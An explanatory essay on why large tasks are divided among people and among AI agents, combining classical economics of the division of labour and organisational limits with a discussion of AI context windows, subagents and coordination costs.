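# Division of labour and the limits of a single mind: why large tasks are split among people and among AI agents

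## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Division of labour means splitting a task so that different workers do different parts of it. Farms, hospitals, factories and ministries all depend on it, and economists since Adam Smith have treated it as one of the main sources of wealth. One explanation for it is that an individual mind is limited. A person can read only so much in a day and think about only so much at once, and a large company or a war involves far more detail than that. Knowledge of the detail therefore has to be spread among many people, and even the most gifted person can't run the whole thing alone.

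The same reasoning now comes up in the design of AI systems. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can take into account only a fixed amount of text at once, and a company's correspondence can easily exceed that limit. Some developers split the reading among many copies of a model, while others prefer a single copy with a good search tool and the highest text limit they can buy. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, an essay on an online forum, uses the phrase "single genius model" for a common picture of AI progress in which one mind simply gets cleverer. It objects that this picture leaves out the cost of running models and the finite amount of text they can hold, and that most human innovation came from organisations and markets rather than lone geniuses.

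### The argument in steps

1. A mind, human or artificial, takes in a limited amount of information per hour and holds a limited amount at once.
2. Large tasks contain more relevant detail than that.
3. So many minds have to share the detail, each holding a part of it.
4. Sharing works only if results pass between those minds cheaply.
5. Greater ability alone does not remove the need, because even a brilliant mind cannot reason about facts it has never taken in.

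The word "relevant" limits the argument to tasks whose outcome depends on a great many details together. A library holds millions of pages, but someone who wants the boiling point of ethanol needs only one line, and a catalogue will help that person more than a hundred assistants would.

Divided work most often disappoints when the parts are hard to coordinate. The coordination cost is the time, money and errors that go into assigning parts, passing information and joining results. If explaining a part takes as long as doing it, splitting gains nothing. George Sivulka, who founded the AI company Hebbia, complains in an essay covered by Fortune (2026) that firms rushed to deploy AI workforces without building the management needed to run them. Sivulka sells AI to large firms, so this is a vendor's impression rather than a measurement. Programmers who supervise several AI systems at once are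 also still limited by what a single mind can review. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, Osmani says they should run only as many in parallel as they can properly review, which for most people is "a low single digit", even though the software can start twenty.

The claim about ability is probably the most open to dispute, because skill can reduce the amount of detail a task requires. An experienced auditor finds the unusual entry in a ledger without studying every line or taking the pages of notes a novice would need. A sufficiently able worker may therefore need fewer colleagues, or none, on tasks that once took a team.

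### Terms for AI systems

Language models read and write text in units called tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A short, common word is usually one token, while a rare or long word is usually several. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the technical documentation for the Claude models, describes it as a "working memory". The instructions, the documents, the descriptions of any tools, the conversation so far and the answer the model is writing all have to fit inside it.

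Current windows cluster around a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that size for all four of its latest models, from Claude Fable 5.2, meant for the hardest work, to the small and cheap Claude Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The software directory TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* page gives the same figures for the successor, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, says Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of about a million tokens, shared by the input, the model's thinking and its answer.

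An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action with a tool, such as searching the web or running a program, reads the result and chooses its next action. Every result goes into the window, so a long job gradually fills it. One remedy is compaction, which replaces the working history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. In Anthropic's apps, according to the company's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, Claude summarises the earlier messages as a conversation nears the limit, and the full history stays on file for Claude to consult.

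The other remedy is to divide the work. A lead agent splits the task, hands out the parts and joins the results, while each subagent does one part in its own context window and reports back. A subagent can read 800,000 tokens and return a page, adding only that page to the lead agent's window. TrustList notes that OpenAI now offers a trial feature for handing work to subagents.

### Reading, holding and having learned

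How fast a mind reads, how much it can hold at once, and what it has already learned can vary independently, most clearly in AI. People who argue about whether one mind can manage a large task often confuse the three.

Speed rarely limits an AI system. OpenAI's highest listed usage tier for GPT-6 Astra allows a customer to send 40 million tokens a minute, or roughly 30 million words, but this total is spread across many requests, each limited to 922,000 input tokens. A customer can therefore send about 43 times as much text in a minute as the model can take in with a single request.

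A model learns general knowledge in training, but its training data normally doesn't include private documents such as a company's email. Recent documents are missing too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the end of the model's training data and 1 September 2026 as its release date, so the data can't include anything written in August. The model has to read both kinds of document within its window. The difference between learning and reading is less sharp in people, since an employee who reads a report on Monday still remembers some of it on Friday. A model starts each new window with nothing from the last one unless someone supplies notes.

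Each limit has its own remedy. Adding workers almost completely solves the problem of slowness, because they can read different parts at the same time. It helps less with the limit on how much one mind can hold at once, because no member holds everything the group holds together.

The size of a model's context window does not closely follow its ability. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists a window of 1,048,576 tokens for a model from 2025, about the same as that of the far stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 costs up to eighty times as much per token as Claude Haiku 5.5 and has the same window. These examples support the claim that a cleverer model does not automatically hold more, but they are weak evidence for any lasting conclusion, since the windows of Anthropic's mid-priced models grew from 200,000 tokens in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a million in the next version. A model's effective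 context, meaning the length up to which it still does a given task well, is also often shorter than the advertised window. The makers differ on how much shorter. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the text grows, while Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises retrieval above 99%.

### What dividing work can gain

The best-known gain from dividing labour is specialised skill. A surgeon who performs one operation every day gets better at it than a doctor who does everything. For AI this gain looks small at present. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* points out that the same few leading models are the best at virtually every task that AI does well, so there is little need for separate models for law and accounting. The investment firm Union Square Ventures starts from a similar premise in *Collaborative Intelligence* and infers that if groups of agents beat single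 large models at all, it will be because specialisation is worth more than general knowledge.

That inference is too narrow, because dividing work has two benefits even when the workers are identical. One is that it saves time. Ten equally fast readers can read ten books in the time one reader needs for one, provided that nobody has to finish one book before starting another.

The other benefit is that people don't have to keep in mind details they don't need. A director who receives a page from the legal department does not have to know the case law behind it. When Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of new mathematical tables in France in the 1790s, sixty to eighty of the workers did nothing but add and subtract. Nine in ten of them knew no other arithmetic, and Charles Babbage reported that they usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. An AI agent benefits by having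 little in its context window except its own task. The risk is that someone may withhold a detail that the worker turns out to need.

### Twenty million words a day

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees who each write 2,000 words a day in messages, notes and reports, for a total of 20 million words. At an assumed but ordinary pace of 240 words a minute, a person can read about 115,000 words in eight hours without a break. Reading one day's output would therefore take 174 people a full working day, or a chief executive working alone 174 days.

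Twenty million words come to about 27 million tokens, or 27 windows of a million tokens each. The figure depends on how a model splits words into tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words, which gives 25 to 33 windows. Anthropic says a million tokens hold about 555,000 words on its current system, which gives 36. All of these are slight underestimates, because the instructions and the answer also take up room.

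Cost is hardly an obstacle to a single reading. At Anthropic's listed prices, 36 million tokens of input cost about $290 with Claude Fable 5.2 and could cost less than $4 with Claude Haiku 5.5. Splitting the text can even be cheaper. According to TrustList, OpenAI doubles the input price of any GPT-6.2 Astra request above 272,000 tokens, so a customer who splits the 27 million tokens into about a hundred pieces pays about $210 instead of $430.

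So far, the money has bought 27 separate readings, and nothing connects them. For example, a salesman in Leeds might promise a customer delivery in March, and on the same day an engineer in Osaka might mention that the part will not pass its tests before May. Neither message is alarming alone, and if they fall into different windows, no copy of the model will detect the conflict.

One way to bring every pair of messages together is to cut the material into 54 parts, each half a window long, and put every part in a window with every other part. This raises the number of windows from 27 to 1,431, and a problem that shows only when three messages are read together could still be missed. Having each copy write a report needs far fewer windows, since 27 reports of 10,000 words fit comfortably into one more. But the reports keep only about one word in 74, and the copy that reads the salesman's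 message has to guess that a delivery date is worth including without having seen anything from Osaka. Human readers also have to leave most of the material out. Even if each of the 174 writes a single page of 500 words, the person at the top has six hours of reading a day.

The example establishes only the volume of words, which is the easier half of the argument. Most of those 20 million words probably matter only to the person who received them. The harder half is establishing how many of them anyone needs to bring together to run the company well, which can't be calculated from the volume.

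### What would count against the argument

The argument would be seriously weakened if one worker with a good search tool regularly matched a team on material many times larger than the worker could hold. That would mean only a small part of the material was relevant and the main task was finding it. Some products already work on this principle. Anthropic, for example, describes the "projects" feature in Claude's apps as loading only the content that bears on the question.

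The argument would also be weaker if a larger context window helped more than extra workers. In Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, a customer reports that after an increase from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens, its agent "actually uses fewer tokens overall". Anthropic chose this testimonial, which has no figures to support it, and the customer did not try a team. Still, it is what we would expect if small windows waste effort and a single agent with more room avoids that waste.

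Two further results would count against the argument. Coordination might take so much effort that teams do worse than a lone worker even on tasks too large for one worker. Or the advantage of teams might shrink as models grow more capable while their context windows stay the same size, which would directly contradict the claim about ability. The argument would gain support from cases where a lone worker fails because the task doesn't fit in its context window, but a team of equally able workers succeeds with the same total token budget. The budgets must match because a team that uses ten times as many tokens may succeed only because it uses more.

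Several kinds of evidence bear on these points. Economists can use theory to work out when splitting a task is worthwhile and when it stops being worthwhile. Historical and statistical records show whether larger populations specialise more and know more, though many other things change along with population. Studies of chief executives, companies and state planners examine real organisations near the limit of what one person can direct. Experiments on AI models measure how much of a long text a single model can use. Controlled comparisons come closest to a direct test, since the experimenter can give the lone worker and the team the same task and the same budget. Runs with hundreds or thousands of agents reach the scale that the argument is about, but a company that pays for such a run has little reason to pay for a lone agent as a comparison.

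## Economic theory: why dividing work raises output and what stops it

### The pin workshop

Economists usually introduce the division of labour with Adam Smith's example of pin-making. In *Of the Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith describes a small workshop where ten men made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. One man drew out the wire, another straightened it, and others cut it, pointed it and ground the top to take the head. Smith counted about eighteen operations, so some of the ten men did two or three. He estimated that a man working alone who had never learned the trade could not have made twenty pins in a day, and perhaps not one. By these figures, the gain in output per man was at least 240-fold.

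The comparison overstates the gain from dividing labour, because the lone man in it is also untrained. Smith's figures for nails are fairer. A blacksmith who was used to the hammer but had never made nails could make 200 or 300 a day, and they were bad. One who made nails among other things could make 800 to 1,000, and Smith had seen boys who had never followed any other trade make more than 2,300. Full-time practice therefore yields between two and three times as much as part-time practice. Each boy blew the bellows, heated the iron and forged the nail himself, so this gain comes from specialising in a trade rather than from dividing the trade into steps.

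Smith traced the gain to three causes. Workers become more dexterous when they repeat one operation. They also save the time they would lose in changing jobs. A weaver who also farms has to walk between loom and field, and even inside one workshop, Smith thought, a man "saunters a little" before he starts something new. Finally, people who give one operation their whole attention tend to find an easier way of doing it, which leads to machines. Smith's example is a boy who opened and shut a valve on an early steam engine. He tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the machine, so that the valve opened and shut without him.

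Smith credited some inventions to workmen and others to people whose trade was to observe everything, and who could therefore combine ideas from distant fields. This is in slight tension with his praise of undivided attention, since it means an economy also needs a few people with a wide view.

Smith argued in his third chapter, *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, that people can specialise only as far as they can sell what they make. A nailer who makes 1,000 nails a day for 300 days has 300,000 to sell, but in the remote Highlands of Scotland he could not sell 1,000 in a year. Farmers there had to be their own butchers, bakers and brewers. Cheap transport widens the market. Smith reckoned that six or eight men with a ship could move as much between London and Edinburgh as a hundred men with fifty waggons and 400 horses, and he thought this was why trades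 first divided along coasts and rivers.

The seasons also limit the division of labour in farming, regardless of how many customers there are. Ploughing, sowing and reaping come at different times of year, so a specialist in one of them would be idle for most of the year. One person therefore often does all three.

### Paying for skill only where the work needs it

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculating engines, thought Smith had missed the most important cause. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he explained that an employer who divides the work can buy exactly the skill each step requires. An employer who gives the whole job to one person must hire someone good enough for the hardest step and pay that wage for the easiest step too. Babbage later found that an Italian writer, Gioja, had made the same point in 1815.

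Babbage calculated how much an English pin factory saved by dividing the work. Ten people (four men, four women and two children) spent a combined 7.7 hours making a pound of pins, or about 5,500. The boy who twisted wire for the heads earned 4½ pence a day, while the man who whitened the pins earned six shillings, or 72 pence. Putting on the heads took more than half the hours, and the women who did it earned 15 pence a day. Labour cost just under 13 pence per pound of pins. If the whitener had done every job as fast as the specialists, his time would have cost 46 pence. Babbage calls this three and three quarter times as much, though his figures give a ratio closer to 3.6.

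The phrase "at the same speed" removes practice, switching and machinery from the calculation, so the whole saving comes from wages. Babbage doubted that practice was a lasting advantage, since after three or four years an ordinary workman would not be far behind one who had never done anything else. The saving on wages lasts as long as different skills have different prices, and the same saving occurs in AI systems where an expensive model plans and cheaper ones carry out the plan.

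Babbage's best example comes from mathematics. In the 1790s the French government wanted new logarithmic and trigonometric tables to suit its decimal measures. Gaspard de Prony agreed to produce them, but calculated that even with three or four able colleagues he would not live to finish. According to a pamphlet that Babbage quotes, de Prony then came across Smith's book at a Paris bookseller's, opened it at the passage on pin-making, and decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

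He set up three groups:

- Five or six of the most eminent mathematicians in France chose, for each function, the formula that many people could most easily compute at the same time. They did almost no arithmetic.
- Seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned the formulas into numbers, handed these out, collected the results and checked them by methods that did not require doing the sums again.
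- The sixty to eighty adders and subtracters described earlier filled in the tables, which ran to seventeen large folio volumes.

Two workshops did the same calculations separately so that each could check the other's results. Gans (2025), in *A Model of the Babbage Firm*, calls the three jobs routing, formulation and computation, and points out that calculating machines eliminated only computation.

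Addition was enough because of the method of differences. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and these differences increase by 2 each time. Anyone who has the starting numbers can continue the table without multiplying. Adding 2 to 9 gives 11, and adding 11 to 25 gives 36, the next square. Babbage explains that nearly all tables that follow a law can be calculated the same way, at least over some range.

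Workers filling in different stretches of a table needed nothing from each other, because the mathematicians had dealt with the connections between the parts when they chose the method. After that, the work needed very little coordination. The company with 20 million words a day has no such method, because nobody can know beforehand that a message from Leeds will bear on one from Osaka. De Prony's difficulty was also a shortage of time. He seems to have understood the whole job, so the tables show that people can divide mental work, but not that the work was too big for one mind to grasp.

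### Why the best worker still hands work over

Even someone who is better than everyone else at everything has a reason to delegate. David Ricardo (1817), an English economist, explained why in a chapter on foreign trade, and economists now call the principle comparative advantage. In a footnote, he imagines two men who both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by 20 per cent at hats and by more at shoes.

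Suppose that in a month a slower man can make 30 hats or 30 pairs of shoes, and a faster man 36 hats or 40 pairs. If each spends half the month on each product, together they make 33 hats and 35 pairs. If the slower man instead makes only hats, he finishes 30, and the faster man can make the other three in a twelfth of the month and spend the rest on shoes, finishing almost 37 pairs. Together they make the same number of hats and nearly 5 per cent more shoes, although neither has become more skilled or worked longer. The gain arises because the faster man gives up 1.1 pairs of shoes for each hat he makes, while the slower man gives up only one.

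Econlib's *Comparative Advantage and the Benefits of Trade* quotes Ricardo's better-known version, in which the two workers are countries. Portugal needs 80 men for a year to make some wine and 90 to make some cloth, while England needs more than 90 to make the same cloth. Portugal should still trade its wine for England's cloth, because making the wine takes 80 men and making the cloth itself would take 90.

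This depends on the better worker's hours being scarce. If the faster man could work in two workshops at once, he would make the hats too, and the slower man could offer only a lower price. An AI system that its owner can copy cheaply is in nearly the same position as this faster man.

People with different strengths can also gain by working together when a product needs several skills. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes an imaginary economy of coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who have the reverse scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, which a single weak skill drags down. A coder or a writer alone rates only 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of both rates 5. An AI that scored 4 at both skills would rate 4, higher than any of these people alone but lower than the team. A firm made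 up of copies of one AI model cannot gain in this way, because the copies are all weak at the same things.

### How large a team should be

None of this explains why a firm that gains by employing ten people does not go on to employ ten thousand. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a paper that first appeared in 1992, put the gain and the cost into one formula. They assume a product that requires a vast number of tasks, all of them essential, and workers who start out identical. A team of n people shares the tasks equally, so each person does 1/n of them. Output per head, y, is then

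y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β

The first term is the gain from specialising. H is the workers' general knowledge, γ (gamma) is how strongly that knowledge raises output, and A is the level of technology. θ (theta) is how much it helps to have fewer tasks. Becker and Murphy derive this effect from practice, because a worker with fewer tasks has more time to learn each one. If θ is 0.5, making a team four times as large doubles the gain per worker.

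The second term is the coordination cost per head, where λ (lambda) is its general level and β (beta) is how fast it rises as the team grows. β is assumed to be larger than θ, because otherwise the cost might never catch up with the gain, and the best team could include everyone in the market.

The best size is the point at which one more member adds as much to the cost as to the gain. Setting the two slopes equal gives

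θ·A·H^γ·n^(θ−1) = β·λ·n^(β−1)

and collecting the n terms on one side gives the best team size, n*:

n* = [θ·A·H^γ ÷ (β·λ)]^(1/(β−θ))

If A·H^γ = 10, θ = 0.5, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, output per head is 10√n − 0.5n. It peaks where the slope of the gain from specialising, 5/√n, equals the slope of the loss to coordination, 0.5, so the best team has 100 members. Each member gains 100 from specialising, loses 50 to coordination and keeps 50. If λ falls to 0.25, the best team has 400 members and each keeps 100.

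| Team size | Gain per head | Output per head, λ = 0.5 | Output per head, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.75 |
| 25 | 50 | 37.5 | 43.75 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 225 | 150 | 37.5 | 93.75 |
| 400 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

With these numbers, halving the level of coordination cost makes the best team four times as large, and spending on coordination rises from 50 a head to 100. In the best team, coordination always uses up the same share of the gain, θ/β, which here is half. A company full of meetings may therefore be well run and simply have grown to its best size. With λ at 0.5, any team of between 64 and 144 people comes within 4 per cent of the best result, so the exact size does not matter much.

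### Coordination or the market

Becker and Murphy think that coordination costs limit the division of labour far more often than the size of the market does, which was the limit Smith described. If market size were the limit, no two people in a city would have the same skill, because they could gain by dividing it between them. Yet any large city has many paediatricians who do much the same work, sometimes within one health organisation. Each could specialise in a few childhood diseases and learn more about them, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to see several doctors. Childhood cancers and liver diseases do have specialists, because the extra knowledge is worth the trouble. Becker and Murphy also ask why England's several pin factories didn't merge and divide the work more finely. Perhaps combining them would have cost more than it gained.

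Coordination here includes managing conflicting interests as well as passing messages. Team members are more tempted to shirk as their share of the output shrinks, and any specialist whose part is essential can withhold work to demand better terms from the rest. Trust, enforceable contracts and market prices make coordination easier. Friedrich Hayek valued prices as a way of using knowledge that is scattered among many people.

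Their evidence consists of examples, and they measured neither λ nor β. They also concede that most of the examples fit Smith's explanation as well as their own. Cities may have more specialists because colleagues are nearby, as they suggest, or because there are more customers, as Smith would say. They accept that Smith is often right about small towns. Still, it is hard to see how a shortage of patients could keep paediatricians in a large city from specialising further.

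Later models include the same trade-off. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) models a firm choosing two workers for a job with two distinct parts. The firm picks two complete specialists when the right people are easy to find, but a less specialised pair becomes the best choice as finding them gets harder. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats teams of AI agents similarly, weighing the gains from specialising against the cost of interactions between agents.

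### Do abler workers need larger teams?

In Becker and Murphy's formula, the best team size grows with knowledge. If A·H^γ doubles from 10 to 20 and λ stays at 0.5, the best team grows from 100 people to 400. They use this to explain why specialisation has grown along with knowledge. Probably no more than 15 per cent of American physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent by the time they wrote. But they also note that physicians in Canada and Western Europe, who presumably have the same medical knowledge, specialise much less, so knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

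The result assumes that coordination reduces output by the same amount however able the workers are. But coordination mostly takes up working time, and abler workers produce more in an hour. If λ doubles along with ability, the best team size stays at 100. Imas and colleagues build their model this way. In their example, the best size of a firm is 1.75/(1 − c) − 1, where c is how well its members coordinate on average, and competence does not appear in the formula. When c is 0.75, the best size is six people. Adding one coordinator, who scores 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordinating, raises it to seven.

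In the fuller version of their model, more competent AI can even shrink firms at first, because AI agents help a human manager get more done. So we can't tell from theory alone whether a more capable worker needs more colleagues or fewer. That depends on whether the extra ability goes into doing the tasks or into working with others, and on how much of the coordination cost is working time.

### What is left for identical AI copies

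Practice, the first of Smith's causes, hardly applies to copies of one AI model. Every copy has the full skill from the start, and without saved notes it processes its thousandth invoice no faster than its first. Copies also lose little by switching jobs. They don't dawdle between jobs, but they do have to read the instructions and documents for each new one, and leftover text from the last job may clutter their context windows.

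Smith's point about machines holds up better. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses the term "work-reducing information" for anything saved from earlier work that reduces the effort later work takes, such as a software library or a table of solved chess endgames. An AI agent can write a program that does in a second what would otherwise take the agent an hour. But it doesn't need to specialise for life to do so, and every other copy of the agent can then use the program. The gain from tools therefore depends much less on dividing the work than Smith supposed.

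Neither Babbage's saving on wages nor comparative advantage applies to workers who have the same skills and the same price. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents may also become good at applying expertise from one field in another, which would further weaken the case for specialists. Developers could still build different agents for different jobs, but it is unclear whether they will. A result in *The Wealth of Agents* (2026) favours generalists, but it assumes that each further improvement in a skill costs more than the last. If the cost is constant, specialising can be worthwhile.

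For identical copies, then, θ may be close to zero. If it is 0.1 instead of 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same (with λ at 0.5), the best team has two members, who produce 9.7 each, compared with 9.5 for a lone worker. Because the formula measures output per head and ignores speed, this implies that a hundred copies should do a hundred whole jobs separately instead of each doing a hundredth of every job, not that only two copies should run. In practice, agents trained together easily fall into working independently, according to a warning from OpenAI researchers relayed by Imas and colleagues. The researchers regard this as a failure to learn to divide labour, but it might be efficient on jobs that one agent can finish alone.

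The copies still have reason to divide a single job, because they finish sooner and each has less to hold in its context window. Becker and Murphy come closest to the second reason when they note that people's limited capacities make it hard for one person to keep acquiring knowledge, and that specialising makes this easier. If an agent works better with less in its window, θ is above zero for a reason unrelated to practice, though it would take experiments to find out how far above.

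The formula also gives a lone worker a modest but positive output. This is reasonable for a pin-maker, who can make a few pins without help, but it poorly describes a job too large for one person's head or one AI agent's context window, where a lone worker might produce nothing useful. Most of the economic case for dividing labour would stand even if human minds could hold unlimited information, as long as practice and working hours still affected output. The case therefore supports the argument about limited minds less than its fame suggests.

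Sunehag cautions that a group may achieve more than any of its members yet need more total work than a single system with their combined resources, because some of the group's work goes into organising itself. Where a buyer can choose between the two, the single system has the advantage. A company with 27 million tokens to read each day does not currently have that choice, because no leading model can hold that many.

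### What narrow work does to the worker

In *Education of Workers*, a passage from much later in *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith warns that the division of labour can damage workers' minds. A man who spends his life on a few simple operations never has to think his way out of a difficulty, so he loses the habit and usually becomes about as "stupid and ignorant" as a person can be. He can no longer judge his country's interests or even many of the ordinary duties of private life. Smith thought hunters and herders stayed mentally sharp because each had to do a bit of everything. For workers, he proposed cheap parish schools that taught reading, writing and accounts, with some geometry and mechanics.

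This is hard to reconcile with the story of the boy and the valve. Smith claims in the first chapter that narrow work makes people inventive, but in the later passage he claims that it deprives them of any occasion to invent. Perhaps both happen, to different people or at different stages, but Smith does not say.

Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, quotes the warning at length and mocks the schools as education "in homeopathic doses". He thought the damage was inherent in the method, because manufacture raises the workshop's productive power by reducing each worker's. A peasant or an independent craftsman needs knowledge and judgement every day, he argued, but in a divided workshop only the workshop as a whole needs them, and what the workers lose is concentrated in the capital that employs them. Babbage admired the system, but his report on watchmaking fits this account rather well. The trade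 had 102 separate branches, and only the watch-finisher, who put the parts together, could work in any branch but his own.

Dull work does not harm an AI copy in this way, because the model is unchanged afterwards. But a subagent can lack an overview just as a worker can. If it has seen only one part of a job, it cannot judge whether that part makes sense alongside the others, however capable it is. In Marx's workshop, the owner and the managers made that judgement, and they had to know enough about every part to direct them all.

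## Economic theory: why one manager cannot direct a large organisation alone

### Attention as the scarce resource

The owner of a small workshop can know enough about every part of it to direct the whole. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, spent much of his career on why this stops being possible as an organisation grows. Economists usually assumed that a decision-maker knows all the options and works out which is best. Simon replaced this assumption with bounded rationality, the idea that people mean to choose well but have limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate, so they look at a few options and take one that is good enough. Garicano and Prat (2011), in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, trace a branch of economics to this idea. They credit the economist Kenneth Arrow with an early statement of the argument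 that an organisation can acquire more information than any individual can, because each person's rationality is bounded.

In 1971 Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). Information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, much as a growing population of rabbits uses up lettuce. A new computer system that sends more reports to an overloaded manager therefore makes the overload worse.

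Simon's remedy was to build departments and machines that take in more information than they put out. They should "listen and think more than they speak", as the essay is quoted on Garden Patch, a site of personal reading notes. A legal department that reads a hundred pages and writes five saves its director time, while one that reads a hundred and writes 120 takes up more of the director's time. The rule covers only quantity, so a department can follow it and still leave out the one sentence that mattered.

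A chief executive may have the authority to make every decision but the time to make very few. *On the Design of Hierarchies* (1999) models a firm whose owners are in this position, so they delegate to subordinates, who are also short of time and delegate in turn.

### Why one firm does not make everything

Limited attention explains why managers delegate. It doesn't explain why firms stop growing, since an overloaded firm could hire more managers.

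In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase came to this question by first asking why firms exist. Market prices coordinate specialists who have never met, so dividing labour does not in itself require a boss. Inside a firm, however, a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to. Coase argued that firms exist because markets are costly to use, since buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow orders within certain limits.

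Firms save some of the costs of using the market, but Coase suggested three reasons why one giant firm might not save the most. Each additional transaction may cost more to organise than the last. The person in charge may make more mistakes in allocating people and materials. And some inputs may cost a large firm more, for example because able people would rather run a small business than a department. Economists called the first two "diminishing returns to management". A firm grows until organising one more transaction costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the work to another firm. Suppose that using the market costs £10 a transaction, and that the firm can organise its first hundred transactions for £4 each, the second hundred for £7 and the third for £11. The firm will organise two hundred transactions itself and use the market for the rest.

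Coase expected the costs and mistakes to increase faster when the work is spread over a wide area, when it is varied and when prices change often. The telephone and the telegraph reduce the cost of organising work over a distance, so they should make firms larger. In a footnote he conceded that the telephone also reduces the cost of using markets, and that firms will shrink if it reduces this cost more than the cost of organising work inside the firm.

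His account is plausible, but he measured none of these costs and didn't show why they must rise. He also allowed several people to fill the role of entrepreneur, so for his account to hold, something must go wrong when a firm adds managers. Later economists built models of what that might be.

### What each handover loses

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled how managers lose control as instructions pass down a hierarchy. One manager can supervise only so many people directly (the span of control), so a larger firm needs more levels. Suppose that each time instructions pass down a level, subordinates carry out a share α of what their superior intended. After k steps, the remaining share is α^k. If α is 0.9, six steps leave 0.9^6, or about 0.53, so just over half the work at the bottom serves the purpose of the person at the top.

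A simplified calculation shows how this limits a firm's size. Let every manager have ten subordinates, pay everyone the same wage and assume that only the bottom level produces anything. A worker who did exactly what the top intended would produce twice that wage. Each extra level then multiplies the workforce by 10 but multiplies useful output by only 10α. Measured in wages, the firm's surplus is

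2·(10α)^k − (1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10^k)

| Handovers | Workers at the bottom | Surplus, α = 0.8 | Surplus, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 100 | 17 | 51 |
| 3 | 1,000 | −87 | 347 |
| 4 | 10,000 | −2,919 | 2,011 |
| 5 | 100,000 | −45,575 | 6,987 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | −586,823 | −48,229 |

With α at 0.8, the optimal firm has 100 workers at its lowest level. With α at 0.9 it has 100,000, and at 0.95 it has 100 billion, more than the population of the Earth. The model is good evidence that any steady loss of control eventually limits a firm's size, but weaker evidence of where that limit is, because a small error in estimating α can change it a thousandfold or more.

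A wider span reduces the number of handovers. With a hundred subordinates to each manager, a million workers are three handovers from the top, and 73 per cent of the original intention survives. But each subordinate gets a tenth as much of the manager's attention, so α would probably fall.

Whether control loss limits an organisation's size may depend on how managers supervise. Calvo and a co-author showed that there is no such limit if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them. Employees who don't know when an inspection will happen have a reason to work all day rather than only during the inspection. Surprise checks deter slacking, but they don't help an honest manager who has misunderstood an instruction.

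Extra levels can also correct mistakes, which a constant α leaves out. Garicano and Prat describe a model by Sah and Stiglitz in which managers judge proposals imperfectly. Suppose each manager independently approves 80 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of bad ones. If two managers must both approve a proposal, the firm accepts 64 per cent of the good ones and 9 per cent of the bad. If approval from either is enough, it accepts 96 per cent of the good and 51 per cent of the bad. A second level of approval is therefore worth having where a bad decision would be disastrous, but it also rejects more good proposals, which harms a firm that depends on new ideas.

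### Splitting a calculation

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled how long an organisation takes to reach a decision, assuming that nobody shirks or misunderstands. Managers in this model are processors of limited capacity. An organisation is efficient if no other arrangement with the same number of managers decides sooner, and none with fewer managers decides as soon.

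Suppose that the task is to add up N numbers, and that a manager can read one number and add it to a running total in one step. P managers working in the fastest arrangement need about

N/P + log₂ P

steps, where log₂ P is the number of times P can be halved before it reaches 1. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, set out how this works. With 40 numbers and eight managers:

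1. Each manager adds five numbers, which takes five steps.
2. Four of them each add the subtotal of one of the other four.
3. Two of those four add the subtotals of the other two.
4. One of the last two adds the other's subtotal and has the answer.

The whole job takes 5 + 3 = 8 steps, while one manager would need 40.

| Managers | Steps until the answer | Numbers read in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
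| 2 | 21 | 41 |
| 4 | 12 | 43 |
| 8 | 8 | 47 |
| 16 | 7 | 55 |

The last column shows how much work coordination adds. The eight managers read seven subtotals as well as the 40 original numbers, so they do 18 per cent more work than one manager would but finish five times as fast. Going from eight managers to sixteen saves only one step. Coordination adds little work because each manager except the top one reports to a single colleague. Eight people form 28 pairs, the kind of count that Fred Brooks made famous among programmers, but only seven of those pairs have to communicate in this arrangement.

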